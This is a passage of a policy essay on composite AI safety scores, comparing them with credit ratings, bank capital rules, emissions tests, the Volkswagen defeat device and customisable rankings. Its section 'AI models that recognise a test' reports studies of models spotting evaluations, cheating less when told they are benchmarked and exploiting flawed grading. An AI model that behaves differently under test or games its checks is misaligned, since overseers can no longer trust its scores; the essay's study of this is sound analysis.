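The first major reform changed when agencies got paid. In 2008 the three main agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, that issuers would pay them up front, whatever rating the agency proposed. In Bolton and colleagues' model, up-front payment removes the reason to inflate a rating, because the fee no longer depends on it. But it doesn't stop ratings shopping, since an issuer can pay for three ratings and publish one. It may also give agencies less reason to do careful work. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want rules that make every rating public and have someone oversee the agencies' methods.

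A requirement to publish every rating can be evaded. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that an agency can give informal advice without calling it a rating. An issuer that gets a bad rating can also change the security slightly so that the rating no longer applies. An AI developer could do the same by making a small change to its model and calling the result a new version. A rule that required developers to publish all results for released models would not have covered Meta's 27 private variants.

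In May 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to the financial reform bill to stop issuers from picking their raters. As HousingWire described the plan, issuers of complex securities would submit them to a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and the board would randomly choose an agency to give the first rating. The Senate passed the amendment, but Barr (2010) reported in *No Franken-scare for Moody's* that investors doubted it would do the agencies much more financial harm.

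Congress then weakened it. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system by rule, as the SEC found "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the study's three options were to assign raters, improve an existing rule on sharing data, or pay agencies in some other way. The study recommended none of them and proposed a roundtable instead.

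The discussion took place on 14 May 2013, according to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page. The proposal seems to have gone no further. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists publications up to April 2026, but none published after the 2012 study is about assigning raters. The duty to act is still in the US Code, but it has no deadline and gives the SEC wide discretion to decide that no action is necessary.

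Under the plan, some agencies might have refused to take part, and an issuer that disliked the assigned agency's rating could still have hired a second agency and advertised the better result. AI developers could do the same if an authority assigned their evaluators at random, unless the authority also controlled what developers could say about any other tests.

The data-sharing rule, Rule 17g-5, did take effect. Issuers have to give agencies they didn't hire the same data they give the ones they hired, so that an outsider can publish an unsolicited rating. GlobalCapital's opinion piece *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* calls the rule "a damp squib" because agencies had little interest in working for free. Independent AI evaluators would have the same problem if developers gave them access but nobody paid for the tests.

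Investors could pay for ratings again. Skreta and Veldkamp think that ratings shopping would then do little harm, because an investor who has seen several ratings won't ignore the bad ones when deciding what to pay. But a rating costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so each investor would prefer that someone else bought it, and too few ratings might be produced.

American law also bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, as Kane (2020) explained in a speech when she headed the SEC's ratings office. The SEC instead relies on disclosure, competition and the rating agencies' internal controls. This restriction rules out much of what Bolton and colleagues recommend, and the findings on Fitch give some reason to doubt that competition will make up for it.

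Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules, which would make a generous rating less valuable. The SEC took its final step towards this in 2023 (Lizarraga, 2023, *Ending SEC Reliance on Credit Ratings*). State insurance regulators kept using ratings. Their association, the NAIC, converts agencies' ratings into its own grades, which affect how much insurers must hold in reserve.

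The old worry has returned in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other lenders outside the public markets. *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (Royal Gazette, 2026) reports on research finding that ratings in this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the NAIC moved in September to tighten its rules on insurers' private credit, including new checks on ratings.

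### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks offer a closer parallel to a developer that helps to calculate its own score. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on them before they reach depositors. Under the basic international rule, the minimum is

capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

A risk weight is a multiplier, so unlike the weights in a composite score, risk weights don't add up to 1. Regulators set them in the standard approach. A loan to a company with no credit rating usually has a risk weight of 100%, so a bank must hold $80,000 of capital for a $1 million loan.

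Since the 2000s, large banks have been able to ask their regulator for permission to use their own estimates of the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A fixed formula turns this estimate into a risk weight. It calculates the share of such borrowers who would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand. It then subtracts the ordinary default rate, multiplies by the share of a loan that the bank loses in a default, and adjusts for the length of the loan.

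Take a $1 million loan with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default. If the bank puts the yearly chance of default at 1%, the formula gives a bad-year default rate of 14.0%, and the capital is

(14.0% − 1%) × 45% × 1.26 = 7.4% of the loan

or about $73,900. If the bank puts the chance at 0.5%, the bad-year rate falls to 9.8%, and the capital is

(9.8% − 0.5%) × 45% × 1.33 = 5.6% of the loan

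or about $55,700. The borrower is the same in both cases. If the loan earns $10,000 a year, the lower estimate raises the return on the shareholders' money from 13.5% to 18%.

There is a good reason to let banks set their own risk weights. With a fixed risk weight of 100%, a loan to a very safe company requires as much capital as a loan to a shaky one that pays more interest, so the rule encourages the bank to lend to the shaky one. The bank also knows its borrowers better than the regulator does, so a low estimate may be accurate, but an outsider looking at one loan can't tell whether it is.

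Regulators wrote the formula for these banks' risk weights, but the banks choose the main number that goes into it. They can therefore change the result a lot, even though the fixed formula makes it look independent. The arrangement would be similar for an AI score if an independent body fixed the weights but the developer ran the tests with its own prompts and judge.

In December 2017 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, limited the benefit with an output floor. A bank must calculate its total twice, once with its own estimates and once with the standard risk weights. If the first total is less than 72.5% of the second, the bank must use 72.5% of the second instead. If every loan at a bank were like the one above, the floor would work as follows.

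| Bank's estimate of yearly default risk | Risk weight | Capital per loan without the floor | Capital per loan with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | $73,900 | $73,900 |
| 0.5% | 70% | $55,700 | $58,000 |
| 0.25% | 49% | $39,600 | $58,000 |

The Basel Committee can't make law, so the floor binds a bank only where its own authorities have adopted it.

The floor is useful because regulators don't have to prove that an estimate is wrong. But it applies to the bank's total, not to each loan. If a bank has two loans of equal size, one at 49% and the other at 100%, they average about 75%, which is above the floor, so the low estimate stands. The floor also makes a bank whose loans really are very safe hold the same $58,000 as a bank that only claims its loans are safe.

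A similar limit could apply to a developer that advertises a safety score using its own weights. Under aiXamine's equal weights, Qwen3.5-27B scores 76.3, which is 23.7 points short of perfect. If a custom-weighted score had to keep at least 72.5% of that shortfall, or 17.2 points, it could be no higher than 82.8. Alibaba could still drop privacy and claim 79.8, but it couldn't present the 99.5 for jailbreaks as an overall score. As with the banks, this would limit how much a developer could gain by choosing its own weights, but it wouldn't show whether those weights were reasonable, and somebody independent would still have to set the standard ones.

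### Defaults are easier to count than AI failures

Credit ratings have one large advantage over AI safety scores, because borrowers who can't pay eventually default, and those defaults provide feedback on the ratings. Becker and Milbourn call this feedback slow and imprecise, since defaults are rare and can come years later. It did arrive in 2007 and 2008, when Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. Nearly a third of those tranches had been rated AAA.

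A supervisor can also check a bank's estimates against its losses. If a bank puts the yearly chance of default at 0.5% for 1,000 similar loans, about five should default in a year. If the true chance is 1%, about ten will. If the bank were right and the loans defaulted independently, there would be ten or more defaults in only about 3% of years, so one year could be enough to raise serious doubts. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so a bank's low estimates can look accurate for several good years before one.

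Suppose a safety score implies that a medical assistant gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, but the true rate is twice that. Over a million conversations, there would be about 20 cases instead of 10, which would be easy to notice if someone counted them all. But a patient who takes the wrong dose may never connect it with the chatbot, or may not tell anyone. If only one case in 20 is reported, the deployer can expect an average of one report instead of 0.5, which is too few to tell the two rates apart.

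The number of failures is only part of the problem. A loan default has a date, a fairly clear definition, and a lender with a strong reason to record it, while many AI failures have none of these. Developers also replace models quickly, so by the time anyone has collected enough cases, the score may describe a model that few people still use.

Reputation gives a developer more reason to be honest about some components than others. Unnecessary refusals are common, and a deployer can find them in its logs within days, so a developer that exaggerated its result on over-refusal would soon annoy its customers. Help with building a weapon is rare, and the people who get it have good reason to keep quiet. A developer therefore has much less reputational reason to be honest about that component, so it is more important that someone else chooses and runs the test.

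## What did car makers do with an emissions test fixed in advance?

European regulators wrote the emissions test for cars, and every carmaker knew the rules before it designed a car. No company could pick the components or weights after seeing its results. The gap between official emissions and what cars emitted on the road still grew wide, so fixing the measure in advance was not enough to keep the score accurate.

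Carmakers had good reason to want low figures. Buyers compare cars by their official fuel use, many countries tax cars by their official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, and the EU fines carmakers whose new cars emit too much on average.

### The settings the old test left open

Until 2017, new cars took a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a set pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, at an average of 34 km/h, and instruments measured the exhaust.

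The test rules fixed the speeds but let carmakers choose much of the setup. They could test in a warm laboratory with the air conditioning off, using tyres that rolled easily and a full battery that the engine didn't have to recharge. They could then declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one. Carmakers also chose and paid the firms that carried out the tests, just as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies.

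The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, has tracked the results for years, mostly by comparing official figures with the fuel records that drivers post on a German website, Spritmonitor.de. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the test, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more.

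A gap that size can make a car look much cleaner even though it burns as much fuel as before. If a car emits 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre in real use, its official figure is 154 with a 4% gap and 117 with a 37% gap, a fall of 24%.

Only part of the gap came from carmakers exploiting the rules. An ICCT report, *From laboratory to road* (2015), estimates that flexibilities in the laboratory test explained more than half of it. The report attributes about a tenth to technologies such as stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is standing still and save more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving. The 2014 edition notes that the NEDC was not designed to measure average fuel use, and that the report's analysis was not meant to incriminate carmakers.

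In the ICCT's 2017 press release *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Uwe Tietge notes that the gap grew much less in the United States, where independent checks on cars already in use had long been standard. The checks are probably part of the reason, but American fuel labels also adjust laboratory results to bring them closer to real driving, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the checks.

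### Volkswagen's defeat device

Carmakers could legally exploit the settings that the NEDC left open. Volkswagen, however, broke the law, and its case involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A diesel engine can keep them low, but doing so uses more fuel or a chemical additive and can wear out parts faster.

Volkswagen's engine software, known as a defeat device, detected emissions tests from signals such as the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the position of the steering wheel. During a test the car runs on rollers, so the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speed follows a published pattern. The software ran the emissions controls in full when it detected a test and turned them down on the road, where nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, nearly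 half a million of them in the United States.

A West Virginia University team commissioned by the ICCT found the problem by driving three diesel cars with portable emissions-measuring equipment on board. On the road, the two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, although both had met it in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The team published its results in 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. Regulators kept testing, and the company admitted the cheating in September 2015. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. It spent far more on buybacks, repairs and lawsuit settlements.

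No choice of weights would have helped here, because the test result was false. The cars would still have passed if regulators had made nitrogen oxides count for nearly the whole score. The fraud was also fairly easy to see once someone looked, because the difference was so large. Three cars were enough to raise serious doubts about Volkswagen, whereas Díaz and colleagues used records from about 302,000 cars to track the much smaller CO2 gap.

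### How far the repairs closed the gap

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with a new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It lasts longer, includes higher speeds, and leaves carmakers fewer settings to choose.

The EU introduced an on-road test for nitrogen oxides and fine particles at the same time. A driver takes the car onto public roads with portable measuring equipment, so software can't simply look for the laboratory's pattern of speeds. At first the EU let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on this test, but it has since tightened the allowance. Even the first version would have ruled out anything like the excess found in West Virginia's two Volkswagens. But the on-road test sets no limit on CO2, so it did little to close the gap in fuel use.

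The third fix was to collect data from cars in everyday use. New cars registered in the EU since 2021 must have a device that records how far they travel and how much fuel they burn. Carmakers and national authorities pass on the records, which the European Environment Agency publishes. Its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

| Cars and official test | Source of road data | Road CO2 above the official figure |
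|---|---|---|
| Registered 2001, NEDC | Drivers' records | 4% |
| Registered 2016, NEDC | Drivers' records | about 37% |
| Registered 2018, WLTP | Drivers' records | about 8% |
| Registered 2021–2023, WLTP | Drivers' records | 11–12% |
| Registered 2023, WLTP | On-board devices | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids registered 2023, WLTP | On-board devices | 401% |

The new laboratory test removed about four fifths of the gap as measured by drivers' records, but the gap then began to grow again. The rate of growth is uncertain because an earlier ICCT study put the gap at 14% for 2022, higher than the new estimate. The growth still suggests that a better test may not fix the problem permanently, because carmakers have had time to learn the new test too.

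The carmakers' association had objected that the ICCT's data weren't fully representative, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Data from on-board devices suggest the association was right, but they show a gap of 18% to 19% for 2021–2023, well above the one in drivers' records. Díaz and colleagues think the drivers' records underestimate emissions because they leave out company cars. However, the on-board data cover only 13% of the non-plug-in cars registered in 2023 and may include too many expensive models.

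The devices have shown how large the gap is but haven't closed it, because a car's official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Nearly all the on-road reduction came from battery-electric cars. Among cars with an engine, the official average fell by 16% and the on-road average by 1%.

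### A weight that regulators got wrong

The table's last row is so much worse than the others mainly because of a single weight. A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from a socket and an engine for when the battery runs down. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes, and regulators combine them with a utility factor, which is the share of driving they assume will be electric:

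official CO2 = u × (CO2 on the battery) + (1 − u) × (CO2 on the engine)

This is a composite score with two components, weighted u and 1 − u. Regulators fix u by a formula that assumes more electric driving for cars with a longer electric range. Unlike most weights in a safety score, u is meant to represent a measurable fact, namely how often people use the car in each mode.

LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on the battery and 160 g/km on the engine. Its official figure is 40 g/km if the assumed electric share is 75%, and 120 g/km if the share is 25%.

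| Assumed electric share | Official CO2 (g/km) | Road CO2 if the true share is 25% | Road figure divided by official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| 50% | 80 | 120 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 40 | 120 | 3 |
| 85% | 24 | 120 | 5 |

The increase in the assumed share of electric driving from 75% to 85% matters most. It lowers the official emissions figure by only 16 grams, but the car's real emissions are then five times the official figure instead of three. A carmaker that fits a bigger battery gets a higher assumed share, whether or not the owner ever plugs the car in.

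The on-board data showed that many owners charge their cars much less often than the formula assumes. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted about 3.7 times their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted five times theirs. The campaign group Transport & Environment later put the average at six times in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Popa (2026), in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, gives the underlying figures from 220,000 cars, which emitted 145 g/km on the road against an official 24 g/km.

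Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but it used official data, and researchers elsewhere found the same problem. In February 2026, Öko-Institut (2026) and two other German institutes reported a considerable gap among about a million plug-in hybrids and warned against weakening the planned corrections.

The EU lowered the assumed electric share in 2025, but Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT in Europe, told newmobility.news (2026) that official figures were still inaccurate. A second correction was due to start on 29 November 2026 for newly approved models, but carmakers wanted the EU to scrap it.

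Carmakers had a lot of money at stake. According to LeRaffl, the EU-wide target for 2025 to 2029 is an average of 93.6 g/km, adjusted slightly for each carmaker, and the fine is €95 per gram over the target for each new car. A carmaker might sell a million cars a year, including 100,000 plug-in hybrids like the one in the table, and just meet its target. If regulators cut the assumed share of electric driving from 75% to 50%, each hybrid's official figure rises by 40 grams and the company's average rises by 4. Unless the company changes what it sells, it owes €380 million a year.

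On 28 November, one day before the correction was due, the European Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the Commission's reasons were to give carmakers temporary flexibility to invest in better hybrids and to encourage longer electric ranges. The German carmakers' association welcomed the proposal. The Commission says that from 2030 it will regularly update the utility factor using real driving data.

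The proposal wasn't final in early December. Member states and the European Parliament could still object, and a committee of member states was due to vote on 8 December.

The Commission's argument has some merit, because a car that can go 80 km on its battery can cover most daily trips without petrol. But this happens only if the owner charges it, and the formula already gives these cars the highest assumed share of electric driving. The freeze therefore prevents some of the highest weights in the system from being checked against the data.

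Fixing a weight in advance can also make a later correction seem unfair. Carmakers planned their models around the utility factor, so correcting it, even with good evidence, now looks to them like changing the rules halfway through. A safety score could have the same problem if developers had spent two years training models towards its published weights, so the rules for revising those weights matter from the start.

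### AI models that recognise a test

AI models can now often tell when someone is testing them, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching their US counterparts within a few months.

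Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if the model then behaves differently, and one small experiment suggests that this can happen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

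If a safety score included the share of honest attempts, Fable 5.2 would lead Fable 5.1 on that component by 23 points without the line and by 46 with it. At a weight of one ninth, the line would add 3 points to Fable 5.2's total, more than the 2 points that separate Claude-4.5 from GPT-4o in aiXamine's equal-weight ranking.

The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a further check is consistent with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts on tests built to tempt models, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed marking system, however, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. Its low rate on the purpose-built tests may therefore be partly because it is good at spotting them.

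Models don't always behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. A model that wrongly guesses what an evaluator wants may therefore get too low a score.

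Developers don't yet say much about how far a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the published results up or down.

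The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because people there wrote the defeat device on purpose, knowing the test results would be false. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI programmed a model to behave well only in tests. Models seem to pick up this ability as they become more capable, and training that rewards good test behaviour might strengthen it without anyone intending to cheat.

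Heavy penalties can deter a car maker from writing a defeat device, and investigators can look for the code. These remedies are less likely to work on an AI developer that doesn't know its model acts differently in tests. The developer may publish a misleading score in good faith, and nobody can find the problem by reading a trained model line by line.

Measuring behaviour in real use should help in both cases, since it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with deployment monitoring and auditing. But OpenAI collects this data from its own products and decides what to publish. European carmakers have to hand over their cars' fuel records, which allowed outsiders to show that the utility factor was wrong.

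## When should deployers set their own weights?

The best reason to let deployers set their own weights is that the same failure does different damage in different products. An invented drug dose is dangerous in a hospital's assistant but hardly matters in a coding tool, where insecure code is a serious problem. In a children's service, the main concern is sexual or violent content.

Suppose three deployers use a model that scores 90 for factual accuracy, 60 for code security and 66 for keeping its answers suitable for children. Each deployer gives a weight of 0.8 to the component whose failures would do the most harm in its product, and 0.1 to each of the other two.

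| Deployer | Score with its own weights | Shortfall from 100 | Shortfall with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 84.6 | 15.4 | 28 |
| Coding tool | 63.6 | 36.4 | 28 |
| Children's service | 67.8 | 32.2 | 28 |

If each deployer's weights match the harm its product can do, its shortfall is proportional to expected harm. The equal-weight score then overstates the hospital's risk by about 80%, and understates the coding tool's by 23% and the children's service's by 13%. A different set of shared weights wouldn't solve this, because weights that suit one deployer are wrong for the other two.

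Deployers also know things that an outsider setting the weights doesn't, such as how often patients ask about doses. And if everyone used the same weights, a developer would gain little in the rankings from making a model unusually good for hospitals. aiXamine offers its profiles for much the same reason. Deployers don't need to run the tests themselves, since they can apply their own weights to the same independent results.

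### What people did with adjustable rankings

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has let the public rank its members, mostly rich countries, by quality of life since 2011. Its Better Life Index covers 11 topics, such as health, housing and income. In the current version, updated in 2025, every topic starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A visitor who raises one topic to 10 and leaves the others at 5 gives it 10/60, or about 17%, of the total weight. The OECD publishes no official ranking and, on its page *What's the Better Life Index?*, leaves the choice of the top country to visitors.

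Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD’s "Better life index"*, asked whether a government could use this freedom to make its own country look good. Sixteen of the 34 countries could come first under some set of weights, but most needed very unusual weights. Across 430 million random sets of weights, Canada, Australia or Sweden came first 96% of the time. About half of the pairs of countries stayed in the same order whatever the weights. By contrast, changing the weights could reverse any pair in aiXamine's top 15. The difference is probably partly because the OECD's list includes weak performers as well as strong ones.

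The OECD still decided how to convert the results to a common scale, giving the best country on each indicator 10 and the worst 0. Mexico therefore got 0 for leisure time, although it was only about two hours a week behind the best countries. A visitor who cared a lot about leisure would have penalised Mexico heavily for a small difference.

It is less clear how many people wanted to set their own weights. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) reports more than eight million visits by the end of 2017 and about 130,000 sets of weights shared by users. That is less than 2% of visits, but we can't tell from this how many people kept the default weights, because some visited more than once and others may have changed the weights without sharing them. Those who shared were also not typical of the public, since 59% were men and more than half were under 35.

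Users' sex, age and region, together with conditions in their country, explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in the weight they gave each topic. Men gave income more weight than women did, for example, but only by about 0.6 percentage points. This counts against ready-made profiles, because a profile designed for a group may suit few of its members.

Some of the variation may have come from confusion, though. Balestra and colleagues warn that users rate each topic separately and may not realise that only the relative ratings matter. Rating everything as very important produces the same ranking as rating everything as slightly important. Hospital staff filling in a custom safety profile could easily make the same mistake.

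RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, built a similar tool for hospitals. *Personalized Hospital Performance Report Card* (Friedberg and Gurvey, 2018) started from the star ratings of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. CMS combined up to 57 measures into seven areas, such as mortality, safety and patients' experience. It weighted four of these areas at 22% each and the other three at 4% each (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Report shows how hospital rating reports can meet patients’ needs more effectively*). RAND instead let users give each area 0, 4, 22, 50 or 100 points, which allows 78,125 combinations.

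Medical Xpress' *Hospital rating tools should allow patients to customize rankings* (2018) describes two of RAND's examples. A pregnant woman's priorities lowered the ranking of a large hospital in central Boston and raised those of two community hospitals nearer her home. The priorities of a man who needed knee surgery reversed the order of two hospitals near Los Angeles. But according to HealthDay (2018), RAND's team picked its examples after calculating the stars for every combination of weights, so these cases don't show how often rankings change. *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?* cites a broader estimate by Barclay and colleagues that changing the weights of the areas being rated would give about a quarter of hospitals a different number of stars.

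RAND meant the tool as a demonstration and had no plans to update it. None of its seven areas was about childbirth, and no choice of weights could fix that. *Properties of the Overall Hospital Star Ratings and Consumer Choice* (2021) similarly concludes that the official stars may be of limited value to patients with specific needs. None of aiXamine's nine services is specifically about children, so a children's service has the same difficulty with it.

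The best evidence that people will use such controls comes from *Personalizing Nursing Home Compare and the Discharge from Hospitals to Nursing Homes* (Mukamel, Amin and colleagues, 2016), a randomised trial with 225 hospital patients who needed a place in a nursing home. Staff gave 118 of them a tablet with an app that let them choose and weight quality measures. The other 107 got the usual list of names, addresses and phone numbers. Most people who had the app said they used it a lot or a great deal, perhaps because they faced an urgent decision and someone had brought it to their bedside.

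Patients who set their own weights in an app often ranked nursing homes differently from Medicare. The American Hospital Association (2016) reported "only minimal agreement" between Medicare's ranking and those of 146 patients who used the app. Mukamel and colleagues reported that about a third ranked the homes in Medicare's order.

Even so, patients with the app were more likely than the others to go to the home with the best official rating in their area. This suggests the app helped partly just by giving people information about quality. The hospital also changed its discharge process for this group, so the trial can't show how much the personal weights contributed.

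### When the deployer reports the score to others

The patients in the trial gained nothing from weights that made a nursing home look better than it was. A hospital that uses a safety score only in private likewise gains nothing from weights that inflate the score, but it can benefit from them once it shows the score to customers, an insurer or a regulator.

Weights chosen in good faith can still produce a misleading public score. Suppose a hospital sets its weights in advance, tests 15 equally good models and buys the one with the highest score. If each total has a random error of 1.7 points, as in the earlier nine-component example, the winner's score will be about 2.9 points too high on average. The hospital's choice is no worse for this, since the models are equally good, but it should have the tests rerun before it publishes the score.

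An insurer can protect itself by asking for the component results and applying its own weights. It mostly cares about failures that lead to claims, so its weights will probably differ from the hospital's. A regulator can do the same if it has the staff. Most customers can't, and they may never ask what went into the total. Letting deployers choose the weights is therefore most harmful when the audience sees only the total.

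### MIPS and the doctors who chose their own measures

Medicare has tried letting clinicians choose the measures that affect their own pay. Under the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), a clinician's performance in one year raises or lowers Medicare's payments to them two years later. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, describes the early rules in *Moving beyond the Merit-based Incentive Payment System* (2018).

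In 2017, the first year, quality of care made up 60% of the score, use of electronic records 25%, and activities to improve the practice 15%. CMS fixed those weights, but clinicians chose their six quality measures from a list of about 300.

Other rules made the choice more valuable. If a clinician reported more than six measures, CMS counted only the best six. For a clinician who performed equally well on nine measures, with a random error of 5 points on each, this would add 2.5 points through luck alone. Some clinicians could see their scores before deciding whether to use their hospital's results instead. Clinicians could also choose easy measures. Of the 403 combinations of measure and reporting method, 113 were "topped out", meaning that nearly everyone did well on them.

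CMS forecast that 95% of participants would avoid a penalty in the first year and 97% in the second. These forecasts are weak evidence about the effect of choosing measures, because participants needed only 3 points out of 100 to avoid a penalty in the first year and 15 in the second. CMS also forecast that 74% of those who got a payment increase in the second year would score at least 70 and earn a bonus for exceptional performance, which is more useful evidence.

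High scores would have mattered more once the pass mark rose to the average, as the law then required from 2019. In MedPAC's example, where the average score was 90, a clinician with 90 would get no increase, while one with 100 could get as much as 22% more from Medicare. A few points gained by choosing easier measures could therefore have been worth a lot of money.

MedPAC voted 14 to 2 to recommend abolishing MIPS. It argued that clinicians' scores weren't comparable because they came from different measures, and that the system encouraged clinicians to pick measures they already did well on rather than improve where they did badly. It also objected that reporting was costly, at $1.3 billion for the first year by CMS's estimate, and that many individual results were based on few patients. It proposed judging voluntary groups of clinicians on a uniform set of measures, which CMS would calculate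 from insurance claims and surveys.

The argument for letting doctors choose their own measures is that they do different jobs. A dermatologist can't be judged by a measure of heart-attack care, and a uniform score for a large group may depend mostly on colleagues the dermatologist never meets. CMS removed topped-out measures slowly, partly out of fairness to specialists who might have had few others to report. Supporters of MIPS also argued that it deserved time to work because clinicians had spent so much preparing for it.

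MedPAC accepted part of this defence. It was open to measures that vary by specialty when clinicians use them to improve their own work, and even when they publish them. But it wanted measures that determine payments to be "comparable, statistically robust, and universal". This distinction makes sense for Medicare, where the payment formula is separate from the public website. It is harder to draw for AI products, because a buyer can award a contract on the basis of a published safety score without using any formula.

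Congress kept MIPS that year. The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018, passed while MedPAC was preparing its report, let CMS continue adjusting the pass marks and weights during the programme's first five years. This could delay the large payment swings, but clinicians would still choose their own measures.

### People who bear the risk without choosing the product

A deployer can choose weights honestly and still leave out much of the harm. Suppose a leak of medical records costs a hospital $100 on average and its patients $900, while a needless refusal costs the hospital $100 in staff time and patients almost nothing. If both failures are equally common, a hospital that counts only its own costs will give privacy and over-refusal equal weights. Counting the patients' losses would raise the weight for privacy to 91%.

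Some people at risk never use the product. If criminals get a coding tool to write software for stealing from bank accounts, the victims have no contract with the tool's deployer and no say in how it weights the safety score. The deployer may still care about jailbreaks because of its reputation or the law, but it has less reason to care than the victims do.

Making deployers pay for more of these losses would bring their weights closer to the total harm. This would work better for a leak that investigators can trace than for a fraud whose victims don't know which tool the criminal used. Where the harm is hard to trace, a floor set by someone else is safer, because the deployer's weights don't affect it. The deployer could still choose the weights for matters that mostly affect itself, such as staff time wasted on refusals.

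Even a well-meaning chooser may not be the person affected. In Mukamel and colleagues' nursing home trial, relatives used the app without the patient 62% of the time, and patients used it alone 16% of the time. Many patients were too ill to decide, and a relative probably knows what the patient would want. A software buyer usually knows much less about the people the software could harm.

### Free weights, a menu of profiles or two scores

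Suppose a clinic wants to advertise a health chatbot for teenagers. The chatbot uses the model from the first example, which scored 90 for accuracy, 60 for code security and 66 for suitable content. Accuracy and suitable content matter equally here, so fair weights might be 0.45 for each and 0.1 for code security, which give an overall score of 76.2.

| Arrangement | Best score the clinic can advertise | What it prevents | What it still allows |
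|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights | 90 | Very little | Putting all the weight on accuracy |
| Menu of the three earlier profiles | 84.6 | Dropping a component or tailoring weights to the model | Picking the healthcare profile instead of the children's one |
| Equal-weight score beside the clinic's own | 90, beside 72 | Hiding the common score | Giving the 90 more prominence |

The clinic can report the fair score of 76.2 only if it is free to set its own weights, but nothing requires it to choose weights that produce that score. Free weights are best kept for private decisions, or for reports whose readers can see the component results and recalculate the total.

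The menu removes the most extreme choices, but the clinic can still gain nearly 17 points by picking the healthcare profile (84.6) over the children's one (67.8). Both names fit a health service for teenagers, so the choice wouldn't look dishonest. An official-sounding name might make the flattering score more convincing. The choice can also matter a lot for real models, since GPT-4o ranks from first to 14th across aiXamine's six profiles.

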